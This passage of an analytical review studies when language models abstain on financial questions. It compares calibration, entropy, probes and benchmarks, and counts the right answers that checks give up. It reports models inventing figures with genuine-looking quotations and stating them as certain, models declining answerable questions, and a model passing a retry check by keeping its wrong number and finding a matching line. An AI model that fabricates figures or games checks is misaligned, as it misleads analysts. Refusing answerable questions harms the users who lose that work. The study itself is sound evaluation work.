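Changing the prompt did more damage. Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 7.3% with a cut-off set using the standard prompt. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit, when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step and the cut-off stayed the same. Setting a new cut-off for the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

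A cut-off calibrated on one set of questions can also make a model decline too many questions in another. Salem and colleagues calibrated the cut-off on a harder, broader exam and applied it to the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 29% of the science questions, and the other two models answered none. With a cut-off calibrated on the science questions themselves, Llama-3.1-8B answered 70%.

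Their remedy sets separate cut-offs for groups of questions, such as easy and hard ones, and requires every group to meet the limit. In 500 trials without a shift, neither Qwen3-4B nor Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the limit. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Error rates fell to about 2%, far below the 10% allowed, so much of the coverage was lost in reducing errors further than the limit required.

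A company that calibrates a model on one year's questions about large firms' revenue has no guarantee that the calibration will hold for next year's questions about footnotes in small firms' filings. It would need new labelled questions whenever the documents, the prompt or the model changed.

### Better signals of uncertainty

A better uncertainty score can let a model answer more questions at the same error rate, whereas changing the cut-off only trades coverage against errors. Lin and Dong replaced one uncertainty score with another that gives more weight to the words that carry the meaning. With Llama on CoQA, coverage rose from 39.1% to 42.6% at almost the same error rate.

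The score they replaced, semantic entropy, is one of the best known. The model answers the same question several times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, and ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69. The two-answer check in the *Nature* article is a minimal version of the same idea.

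Like that check, semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats every time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such cases when Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions. A large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of about 0, so no cut-off on entropy could separate the right from the wrong.

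They therefore added a probe, a simple statistical model that reads the language model's internal activity just before it answers and estimates the chance of a correct reply. It learns from questions that the researchers have already graded. On the trivia questions, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, where 0 is a perfect ranking, was:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
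| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.073 |

Combining the probe with entropy halved the excess for Qwen, where the problem was most visible, and helped Gemma. For the other two models, it was slightly worse than entropy alone. Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. It reduced the excess in 27 of 36 comparisons across all their models, question sets and entropy measures, but in only 7 of the 12 comparisons with semantic entropy, the strongest of the three measures. Each comparison rests on about 150 test questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

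Semantic entropy works with any model that can answer the same question repeatedly, but it required ten extra answers per question in this experiment. The probe needs only one pass but requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service rarely give.

Nguyen and colleagues used models' internal signals to decide whether a question has an answer. In ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they found a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, that push the model towards answering or abstaining. The push to answer builds up in the earlier layers, and the push to abstain comes later and is often too weak to reverse it. A small network trained on these components made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models did by default.

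The model wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%. Together with the published accuracy, this implies that the share of unanswerable questions it wrongly attempted also fell, from about 30% to about 25%. Changing the cut-off alone could not have achieved both improvements. These figures don't measure wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Asking the model what it would need to know

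Prompting can also produce a signal for when to abstain, without access to the model's internals. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the pieces of information a question requires and rate their confidence in each. If the average was at least 0.9, the model answered from the pieces that passed. Otherwise it abstained. The procedure takes three model calls.

Şenol tested eleven models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions designed around common misconceptions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. Both measures improved for every model, but coverage fell to 87.6%.

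Most of the abstentions were misplaced, though. On average, 68.7% were on questions that the same model had answered correctly with ordinary prompting. Right answers fell from about 87% to 79% of all questions, so the method lost roughly two right answers for each error it avoided. It is therefore worth using only if avoiding one error matters more than getting about two right answers.

In the baseline, where models were asked directly, eight of the eleven, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, got between 89.0% and 89.2% right. Models that far apart in ability should not score nearly the same, so something other than knowledge, perhaps faulty or ambiguous questions, may be limiting the scores. If so, a model could not detect some of the remaining "errors" by examining its own knowledge.

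On 300 ordinary factual questions with short written answers, the method had a much better trade-off, avoiding more than four errors for each right answer it lost. Across five models, wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 58.8% to about 56%. The two tests use different models and grading, but the models' initial error rates also explain part of the difference. Even a rough signal will often flag wrong answers when a model errs on four questions in ten, but the same signal will mostly flag right answers when it errs on one in eight.

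## Do models invent figures when a financial document lacks them?

Models do invent figures that a financial document lacks, but how often they do so depends heavily on the test. Since 2025, researchers have reported failure rates from zero to almost 80% on questions the document can't answer. In the most detailed test, models gave wrong figures with genuine-looking evidence more often when the answer was on the page than when it was missing.

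### FinanceBench

The early financial benchmarks asked only questions that the documents could answer. One of the most widely used is *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), from a team led by Patronus AI, a company that tests AI systems. It has 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies, with answers drawn from 361 filings and earnings reports released between 2015 and 2023. Annotators with finance training copied figures from the annual statements, and templates turned these into 7,983 of the questions, such as what Boeing's cost of goods sold was in 2022. The rest cover topics such as dividends and the stability of profit margins.

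Islam and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on 150 of the questions. They read every reply and labelled it correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. The table gives results for five of the combinations. Accuracy when attempted is calculated from the counts.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, searching all the filings | 29 | 104 | 17 | 22% |
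| GPT-4 Turbo, searching all the filings | 29 | 20 | 101 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, searching the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole filing in the prompt | 118 | 26 | 6 | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, only the pages with the evidence | 128 | 22 | 0 | 85% |

With the same search over all the filings, Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo each got 29 questions right, but Llama 2 gave five times as many wrong answers. The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval answered wrongly or refused on 81% of the questions. Llama 2 had the same percentage, because the figure combines wrong answers with refusals and so doesn't show the main difference between the models, which is how often they answered wrongly instead of refusing.

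Most of GPT-4 Turbo's refusals seem to have come from poor retrieval. When it received the whole filing instead of search results from it, it declined 52 fewer questions, giving 43 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. Its coverage rose from 61% to 96%, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted stayed at 82%. It still got 22 questions wrong when given exactly the right pages.

Islam and colleagues considered a refusal arguably better than a wrong answer, but they counted it as a failure, even when the model explained where to find the figure. Every question has an answer in the filings, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would decline if the figure didn't exist. Some later users of the benchmark don't separate refusals from errors. *AgenticRAG* (2026), which tests a system for searching company documents, uses the same 150 questions and scores only whether the answer is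 correct.

### Taking away the document

*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduced FailSafeQA, a benchmark that includes questions a model should decline. It has 220 examples based on 10-K reports from 1998, 1999, 2017 and 2018. In one version of each example, the prompt contains no document because the user's upload failed. In another, the prompt contains an unrelated filing. In both cases, the model should point out the problem and decline to answer.

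Each example also has five versions that the model should answer: the original question, three rewordings (with spelling mistakes, with words missing, or without financial terms), and the original question with scanning errors in the document. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, rates every reply from 1 to 6, and 4 or more is a pass. Robustness, R, is the share of examples on which a model passes all five of these versions. Context grounding, G, is its average pass rate on the two versions it should decline. Kamble and colleagues combine them in a score that gives more weight to declining:

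Compliance = 1.25 × R × G ÷ (0.25 × G + R)

A program that declines everything has an R of 0, and one that never declines has a G of 0, so both score 0. The table shows five of the 24 models.

| Model | Passed, unrelated document | Passed, no document | Robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 95% | 66% | 83% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 68% | 85% | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 67% | 51% | 90% | 0.63 |
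| GPT-4o | 52% | 43% | 85% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 22% | 80% | 0.41 |

The five models were similarly robust but differed widely in how often they declined. Nearly every model did worse when the prompt had no document than when it had an unrelated one, although a missing document should be the easiest case to notice. The models also failed more often on requests to write something, such as a blog post, than on questions. GPT-4o declined 25% of the writing requests it should have declined, compared with 50% of the questions.

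Kamble and colleagues work at Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin. Palmyra-Fin's lead of 0.01 over the runner-up, Qwen2.5-32B, is too small to mean much with 220 examples, and the judge is also a Qwen model.

They also say o3-mini "fabricated information in 41% of tested cases". That figure is 100% minus the model's average pass rate on the two versions. Under their rules, an ideal reply also avoids general knowledge, so some of those failures may have been correct answers from memory.

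### Taking away the numbers

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FINTRUST*, took 1,000 questions from existing financial tests and deleted all the relevant numbers from the text and tables, leaving the rest of each document in place. The model had to give a number, or "None" if it judged the question unanswerable, and say whether it was certain. A separate set of 800 questions tested calculation with the numbers present. The table shows results for six of the eleven models.

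| Model | Invented a figure | Share of invented figures given as certain | Correct on the calculation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.5% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.9% | 93% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.6% | 96% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 21.5% | 98% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 82% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.4% | 94% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini were equally good at calculation, but GPT-4.1 mini invented figures far more often. Qwen3 invented the fewest and was much worse at calculation than either. Three models trained for finance invented figures for 25% to 31% of the questions, so their training gave them no clear advantage. Asking the models whether they were certain wouldn't have caught many of the invented figures, because they usually answered yes.

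All 1,000 questions lack an answer, so they can't be used to measure how often a model declines questions that do have one. The calculation set doesn't solve this problem, because its documents are about 20 times as long on average and its questions come from a different source.

Hu and colleagues also ran the FailSafeQA questions on eight newer models. The average ratings were 5.6 to 5.9 on the questions the models should answer and 3.1 to 4.5 on the ones they should decline. These averages are hard to interpret, since an average of 4 could mean that every reply just passed or that half were excellent and half were invented. Kamble and colleagues had warned against averaging the ratings because they are categories.

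### Taking away a condition

Some questions include plenty of numbers but omit a condition that determines the answer. For *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese for financial analysts and accountants. They wrote 842 incomplete versions by removing a necessary condition, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method.

The incomplete questions kept their original answer key, so a model counts as accurate if it fills the gap with the examiner's assumption, while one that says the question can't be answered would be marked wrong. On the English questions, GPT-5.1-mini scored 81% on the complete set and 89% on the incomplete one. One incomplete question asked what an auditor should do after discovering a misstatement caused by fraud, but didn't name the auditing standard. The model assumed a standard without saying so, chose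 the two expected options and gave its confidence as 85.

In another test, Dai and colleagues replaced the expected answer to each incomplete question with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini chose that option for 68% of the English questions and 31% of the Chinese ones. Five general-purpose models averaged 66% and 40%. When asked how far a bond's yield would fall, GPT-5.1-mini replied, "I can't answer this question. 20 seems the right answer."

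Choosing "None of the above" isn't quite the same as abstaining, because a model could assume the usual condition, work out the usual answer and reject the options because that answer isn't among them. The models' explanations suggest that they often failed to identify what was missing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose "None of the above" for 89% of the English questions but identified the missing condition in only 21%. The finance model Fin-R1 had the highest identification rate of the eight models, at 43%.

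Three reasoning models have exactly the same published accuracy with and without "none of the above" as an option, to two decimals and in both languages. Dai and colleagues infer that these models treat the option like any other, but six exact matches look more like one set of results printed twice.

### Filing-Evidence

Nandula's Filing-Evidence, the November 2026 benchmark that reproduces the analyst's missing page, avoids some of these problems by asking the same models both kinds of question in the same format. It uses 90 filings, the latest 10-K and 10-Q from each of 45 large US companies. The correct answers come from inline XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings to record details such as value, unit and period.

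Of its 1,000 questions, 875 come with the page that has the answer, a neighbouring page and a random page, in shuffled order. For the other 125, the pages provided don't contain the figure. The model has to return either "not found" or a number with its scale, its page and a quotation of the line it came from. A program without access to the right answer then checks that it can read the reply, that the page was one of the three, that the quotation matches the page word for word and that the number appears in the quotation.

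Nandula tested ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the table, a right answer counts only if its evidence passed the checks. For the 875 answerable questions, "undetected errors" are wrong answers whose evidence also passed. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives these errors as a share of all passing answers to those questions.

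| Model | Correct, of 875 | "Not found", of 125 | Undetected errors | Share of passing answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 124 | 36 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 112 | 15% |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 121 | 64 | 9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 118 | 110 | 15% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 124 | 77 | 12% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 97 | 117 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 110 | 102 | 17% |
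| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 116 | 151 | 23% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 125 | 105 | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 121 | 70 | 32% |

The models correctly replied "not found" to between 77.6% and 100% of the 125 questions with no answer. The rank correlation between this rate and accuracy on the answerable questions is about zero. Nemotron declined all 125 but answered only 42.3% of the answerable questions correctly. OLMo declined 121 and answered about one in six of the answerable questions correctly. Gemma was much more accurate than either on the answerable questions but invented answers most often.

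A model can therefore get a perfect score on the 125 unanswerable questions without being able to tell when a figure is missing. On the answerable questions, Nemotron gave about 370 right answers and 105 undetected errors. For the remaining 400 or so, it either declined to answer or gave an answer that failed a check. If it declined many of those, its 125 out of 125 may partly reflect a general tendency to say "not found".

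The two abilities can improve together. Qwen3-8B, an older model that Nandula included for comparison, declined 88 of the 125 and made 94 undetected errors. Qwen3.5-9B declined 124 and made 36 undetected errors.

The ten models together failed to decline in 6.6% of cases, much less than in the 2025 tests. Newer models explain only part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, answered 35% of the questions it should have declined in FailSafeQA, but 12% in Filing-Evidence. In Filing-Evidence, models can give "not found" as a standard reply and must support any number with a quotation, which probably makes declining easier. But FinTrust also had a standard reply, "None", so the format can't fully explain the lower rate.

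### Real numbers in the wrong place

The ten models' answers to the 125 questions included 73 that were invented but still passed every check. To pass, each number had to appear in a line on one of the supplied pages, so the models had taken a real number and presented it as the missing one. This is harder to spot than a number that appears nowhere in the file.

Yadav and colleagues found the same behaviour in questions about Indian mutual funds. When a lookup tool returned a sparse record with a different figure from the one the user wanted, three models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases, compared with 7 when the same questions came with clearly labelled data. The labelled records also contained the right figure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, of all 162 answers based on sparse records, only one included a question to the user.

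In Filing-Evidence, misreading was a bigger problem than inventing. The models made 944 undetected errors on the answerable questions, or 10.8% of those attempts, compared with 5.8% when the figure was missing. Nandula's grading program sorted the 944 by fixed rules:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Right digits, wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Another period or column on the right line | 30% |
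| Wrong item | 13% |

If a table in millions shows 3,145 and a model reports 3,145 thousand, the answer is wrong by a factor of a thousand, even though the model's quotation is genuine and contains the number. Thirty of the answerable questions came with an evidence page that didn't state the units, so the models may have had to guess. Excluding those questions reduces the share of scale and unit errors only slightly, to 54%.

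The Bank of America error described earlier shows how a wrong period gets through. The question was about the nine months ended September 30, 2025, and the quoted line reads:

(1,496)  636  (2,874)  3,145

Brackets mean a negative number. The benchmark used each company's latest filing as of mid-November 2026, so this is presumably the report for the third quarter of 2026. Such reports usually show the latest quarter, the same quarter a year earlier, the latest nine months and the same nine months a year earlier. If the numbers here follow that order, the correct answer is the last one, and Qwen3.5-9B's −2,874 covers the same nine months of the wrong year. Its answer was $6,019 million too low and reported a gain as a loss.

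The answer passed because none of the checks involves the column heading, the only thing that distinguishes the four numbers. Nandula suggests having models also quote the column heading and the statement of units, so that a program can check how they relate to the figure.

The benchmark also misses sign errors. Filings show negative values inconsistently, so the scoring ignores the sign and would have accepted −3,145 in place of 3,145.

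Most of the models did worse on earlier periods. Ministral, for example, correctly answered 93% of questions about the current period in the main statements, but 65% of those about the previous period. Together, the ten models correctly answered 79% of the current-period questions, but only 46% of those about business segments and 41% of those whose answer was in ordinary prose.

Larger systems make similar mistakes. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, reports that many failures occur after a system has found relevant evidence, for example when it reads the wrong row of the right table or overlooks the time period. In *NumTrace*, Claude Opus 5.5 also made a scale error, reading dollars as thousands.

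One researcher, Nandula, produced Filing-Evidence, and an AI assistant did the quality control. In its last review, the assistant rated 98 of 100 questions acceptable. Nandula planned to check a sample of the error categories by hand but didn't, so the 57% and 30% figures depend entirely on the program's rules.

### Retrying and reasoning

Nandula tried two ways of improving the results without training the models further. In the first, a model whose answer failed a check was told which check it had failed and got a second attempt. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced undetected errors, and for four models it significantly increased them.

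Across the ten models, retrying added 204 right answers and 79 undetected errors. About 28% of the newly accepted answers were wrong, compared with 15% of those accepted the first time. Retrying is worthwhile only if an error does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A model can pass on the second attempt by keeping its wrong number and finding a line that contains it.

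The second method was turning on reasoning mode, which five of the ten models have. For gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons, the comparison was between low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Correct, plain → reasoning | Undetected errors, plain → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% → 82.3% | 110 → 61 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% → 81.3% | 64 → 38 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% → 80.7% | 112 → 56 |
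| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% → 54.4% | 105 → 72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% → 74.6% | 36 → 16 |

Undetected errors fell for all five models, although Nemotron's improvement wasn't statistically significant. Four models also gave more right answers, so they can't have reduced their errors just by answering fewer questions. But the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text.

Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell with reasoning largely because of a limit on the length of its replies, rather than because of caution. Nandula stopped every model after 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen reached the limit on 180 questions, and 88 of those replies contained no readable answer. On the 699 answerable questions that it finished, it was right 85.1% of the time with reasoning and 84.4% without. The published figures imply that on the other 176 answerable questions, its right answers fell from about 134 without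 reasoning to 58 with it, a loss larger than the whole drop in its score. The limit may also explain part of the fall in its undetected errors, since a reply cut off early often contains no figure that could be wrong.

### One airline's accounts

*Best LLM Tools for Financial Analysis 2026* (2026), a small case study by JurisTech, a company that sells software to lenders, also uses the phrase "hallucination resistance". Testers removed parts of the profit and loss statement from a quarterly report by the airline AirAsia, then asked six models for financial ratios that depended on the missing parts. They scored each model from 0 to 100 for accuracy, acknowledging the gaps and not making up figures.

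GPT-5.4 came first. It couldn't find net sales in the statement, so it used the revenue figure from the notes and disclosed the substitution. It reported other missing values as unavailable when it had no valid substitute. Claude Opus 4.6 came second. It labelled its estimates as estimates but calculated them inconsistently. Qwen 3.6-Plus invented executives as well as figures, and GLM-5.1 mixed quarterly and full-year numbers in one calculation.

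JurisTech counts any number a model gives for data it can't have seen as a failure. GPT-5.4's substitute doesn't break that rule, because the revenue figure was in the notes. But JurisTech also says that Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated revenue because it was absent from the document. If GPT-5.4 could find revenue in the notes, Gemini might have too. Its figure would then be a hallucination only if it didn't match the notes, or if Gemini presented it as something else.

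Other testers give labelled estimates less credit. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of web research, includes "hallucination-resistance" items whose right answer is "not available". In one, models must find the gross margin on a line of Qualcomm chips, which the company doesn't disclose. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure wasn't available and scored 1. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3%, citing a blog post, and scored 0. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% with its method and scored 0.5. An analyst might well find that range useful, as long as the explanation stays with it.

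Testing with a single altered report can show that a model is capable of inventing a figure, and how, but not how often this happens, and it can't support a ranking. The ratios don't count as separate trials because they all depend on the same missing lines. A model that handles one document correctly could still fail on up to 95% of similar documents, at the usual 95% confidence level. For Nemotron, which was right on all 125 of its questions, the corresponding limit is 2.4%.

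JurisTech's follow-up shows that such rankings are unstable. In May 2026, JurisTech (2026) gave eight models 45 multiple-choice questions, including 30 on science and finance that had no right answer. After its first study, JurisTech had advised against using Gemini 3.1 Pro with incomplete documents, but this time the model came first. GPT-5.4 was rated "Fair" when told to "Answer questions" but "Very Good" when told to give truthful and honest answers. MiMo V2.5 Pro came last, although it had the second-lowest hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience at the time.

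JurisTech attributes Gemini's different results to the length of the AirAsia report. This is plausible, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell whether length was the cause.

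## How many correct financial answers are lost when wrong ones are withheld?

In published tests, checks that withhold doubtful financial answers have lost from one right answer for every ten wrong ones removed to almost nine right answers for every wrong one. Several lose roughly one right answer per wrong one, so they are worth using only if a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right one does good.

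Suppose a check withholds R right answers and W wrong ones, and each wrong answer carries a penalty of L points. The system gives up R points and avoids losing L × W, so the check breaks even when L = R/W. For example, a check that withholds 10 right answers and 5 wrong ones breaks even at a penalty of 2.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also removes some errors. If 80% of a system's answers are right, random withholding removes, on average, four right answers for each wrong one, so it breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the credit for a right one. A check is better than chance only if it breaks even at a lower penalty.

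### FinVerify and 357 agent answers

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on 357 answers that AI agents had given to multi-step questions about company finances, of which 190 were wrong. One agent read the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. About three-quarters of the errors came from missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two were arithmetic or sign errors, so repeating the agents' calculations would have caught very few.

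FinVerify uses a language model to list the numbers behind an answer, with the period, unit and a quotation for each. Ordinary code then discards any quotation that isn't in the evidence and applies up to five checks, covering dates, sources, comparability, arithmetic and financial definitions. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies, rejects it if a check finds a violation, and abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

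Guan and colleagues compared this with a model judge, which reads the question, evidence and answer, then decides whether to accept the answer. The table shows what a user would receive.

| Answers delivered | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 167 | 190 | −23 |
| Those the judge accepts | 155 | 120 | 35 |
| Those FinVerify accepts | 69 | 21 | 48 |

FinVerify withholds 86 more right answers and 99 more wrong ones than the judge, so it scores higher than the judge only when the penalty per wrong answer exceeds about 0.87. The judge withholds 12 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so using it is better than delivering every answer when the penalty exceeds about 0.17. FinVerify delivers 69 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so its score is negative above a penalty of about 3.3, and the user would then be better off with no answers. An analyst who needs to be 90%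 sure of a figure, which corresponds to a penalty of 9, couldn't rely on either method.

FinVerify delivered 90 of the 357 answers, or 25%. The paper reports its coverage as 81.2%, which is the share of answers on which FinVerify made a decision, and most of those decisions were rejections. The judge delivered 77% of the answers, and its reported coverage is 99.7%.

FinVerify is designed to reject an answer only when it has proved a violation, yet 65 of the 200 answers it rejected were right. Guan and colleagues don't analyse these cases. Of the 67 answers on which it abstained, 33 were right and 34 were wrong, so delivering them would barely change the score at a penalty of 1.

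The comparison probably favours FinVerify. Guan and colleagues designed its checks around the same 190 errors they tested it on, and FinVerify could read tables from the companies' annual reports that the judge couldn't. They also used only one prompt for the judge, and a stricter one might have made it deliver fewer wrong answers.

### The same checker on other questions

Guan and colleagues ran both systems on four more sets of answers, all from Claude Haiku 4.5. The next table compares each system with delivering every answer, showing the right answers lost, the wrong answers removed and the break-even penalty.

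| Questions | Random withholding | Judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers | 0.9 | 12 for 70 (0.2) | 98 for 169 (0.6) |
| 67 from FinanceBench | 2.0 | 22 for 12 (1.8) | 16 for 18 (0.9) |
| XBRLFiling: subtotals in SEC filings | 5.2 | 247 for 92 (2.7) | 17 for 95 (0.2) |
| FinQA: calculations from text and tables | 5.2 | 333 for 67 (5.0) | 86 for 44 (2.0) |
| TAT-QA: similar, from annual reports | 10.0 | 338 for 39 (8.7) | 40 for 11 (3.6) |

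On FinQA, TAT-QA and the FinanceBench questions, the judge did barely better than withholding answers at random. On TAT-QA, it accepted only 218 of 600 answers, while FinVerify accepted 544. The judge's accepted answers were slightly more accurate (93.1% against 92.1%), so ranking by accuracy on accepted answers would put it first, even though it withheld 338 correct answers.

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could fetch the figures that companies had tagged in their filings. In one example, Haiku gave Texas Instruments' total current assets as $8,946 million. FinVerify added up the five components the company had filed, including $4,804 million of inventory, and got $13,750 million. It rejected Haiku's answer, although it had already calculated the right one. A formula of this kind was available for 591 of the 600 questions. A company with the same data could often correct a wrong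 answer instead of withholding it, so coverage wouldn't have to fall.

### Looking for the figure on the page

A much simpler check is whether the number in an answer appears on the page that is supposed to support it. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* applied this check to the answers that Islam and colleagues had labelled by hand for FinanceBench. Tesseract Academy published the study and its code on its own website in July 2026. The study first reproduced FinanceBench's best-known result from the same labels.

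Of the 2,400 labelled responses, 1,617 gave a figure, and 68.8% of those were right. The check flagged 39.5% of the 1,617 answers. Withholding the flagged answers raised accuracy among the rest to 78.0% and reduced coverage to 60.5%. Per 100 answers, this removes about 18 wrong ones and loses about 22 right ones, so the check breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.2 times the credit for a right one.

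The check flags so many right answers because financial questions often ask for a calculated figure, such as a ratio or a three-year average, that isn't printed in the filing. For 32 of the 51 questions with a numeric reference answer, that answer doesn't appear in the evidence. Tesseract Academy tried excusing any answer that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers on the page, but this excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers, because dozens of numbers can be combined to match almost any answer.

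The check also missed about 43% of the wrong answers. A number can be on the page and still come from the wrong row or column, as many did in Filing-Evidence.

The result depends on having the right page. FinanceBench specifies which page holds the evidence, and that page contains a median of 69 different numbers, compared with 1,270 in a whole filing. With that many numbers, a wrong figure will often match one by chance. When Tesseract Academy searched the whole filing, the check caught only 3.6% of the errors, and the answers it flagged were right slightly more often than the rest. Tesseract Academy recommends using the check on whatever passage a system retrieves. If the system retrieves the wrong passage, the check would flag more correct answers, but the study didn't test this effect.

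Another of its checks recalculates any arithmetic that a model writes out. About 91% of the answers that failed this check were wrong, so withholding them breaks even at a penalty of only 0.1. The check flagged just 1.4% of answers, so adding it to another check would lose few extra correct ones, but it caught only 4% of the errors.

### Why the cost rises as models improve

When a model makes fewer errors, a check tends to lose more right answers for each error it removes, as in Şenol's tests. In Tesseract Academy's study, about 93% of the answers the page check flagged were wrong for a system that got 78% of its answers wrong, but only 21% were wrong for a system that got 11% wrong. The break-even penalty was therefore about 0.08 for the first system and 3.8 for the second. FinanceBench's answers come from 2023 models, so the average of 1.2 probably understates the break-even penalty for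 a current model.

The mix of questions has the same effect. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes a system for tax problems that calls the model a second time to check the facts for contradictions, and can abstain if it finds any. It abstained on 70% to 83% of the contradictory problems, and accuracy on consistent ones fell by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. Suppose the system would otherwise answer every contradictory problem wrongly. The check then breaks even at a penalty of 0.7 or less if one problem in ten is contradictory, but the break-even penalty could be as high as 7 if only one in a hundred is.

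*FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning, tested a detector that predicts whether a question contains enough information to answer. Answering only the questions that passed raised accuracy from 57.55% to 85.92% but cut coverage to 23.7%. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from about 58 to 20 and wrong ones from 42 to 3, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.95 times the credit for a right one. Random abstention at the same rate left accuracy unchanged, so the detector was clearly better than chance. But it withheld answers to 53.3% of the questions that experts considered answerable. About half the test questions depended on missing context, compared with a quarter of the full benchmark, so on the full benchmark the detector would probably lose more right answers for each error it removed.

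### Abstention in a banking assistant

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer bank customers' questions from retrieved passages and to reply "I don't know" when the passages don't contain the answer. The lead author works at Backbase, which supplies banking software. More than 40 financial institutions use the model. The test has 258 questions from three institutions.

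| Model | Abstained | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, from which FinRAG-12B was made | 4.3% | 0.964 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 0.936 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 0.900 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answers, rightly or wrongly. Gemma abstained least and has the highest F1, although Katerenchuk and colleagues call its abstention rate unsafe. A version of FinRAG-12B that declined only one of the 258 questions scored even higher, at 0.972.

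The paper doesn't report how many of the questions were unanswerable, but its other results imply a minimum. One version of the model declined 120 questions and was right to decline 39% of them, so at least 47 questions (18%) had no answer in the passages. The version that declined only one question must have answered all 47. If those answers had counted as errors, its F1 couldn't have been above about 0.90. The published F1 therefore seems to exclude unanswerable questions, so it wouldn't penalize a model for inventing answers to them.

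A model that declined exactly the right questions would have abstained at least 18% of the time. GPT-4.1's rate of 20.2%, which Katerenchuk and colleagues describe as excessive, is therefore at most about two percentage points too high. FinRAG-12B's rate of 12.0% is too low. Even if all 31 of its abstentions were justified, it answered at least 16 questions it should have declined, and Gemma answered at least 36 such questions.

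Katerenchuk and colleagues don't report how many abstentions were justified for any of the three models in the table. The nearest figure is for a version trained in the same two stages as FinRAG-12B, which declined 34 questions, 19 of them unanswerable and 15 answerable. If it would have answered all 15 correctly and invented answers to the other 19, its abstentions break even at a penalty of about 0.8 per wrong answer. It also answered at least 28 of the unanswerable questions. GPT-4.1's abstentions may have been more or less accurate.

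At a large US credit union, FinRAG-12B resolved 84.5% of customers' queries without passing them to a person, compared with 77.4% for an older model. This rate is closer to a measure of coverage than of accuracy, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

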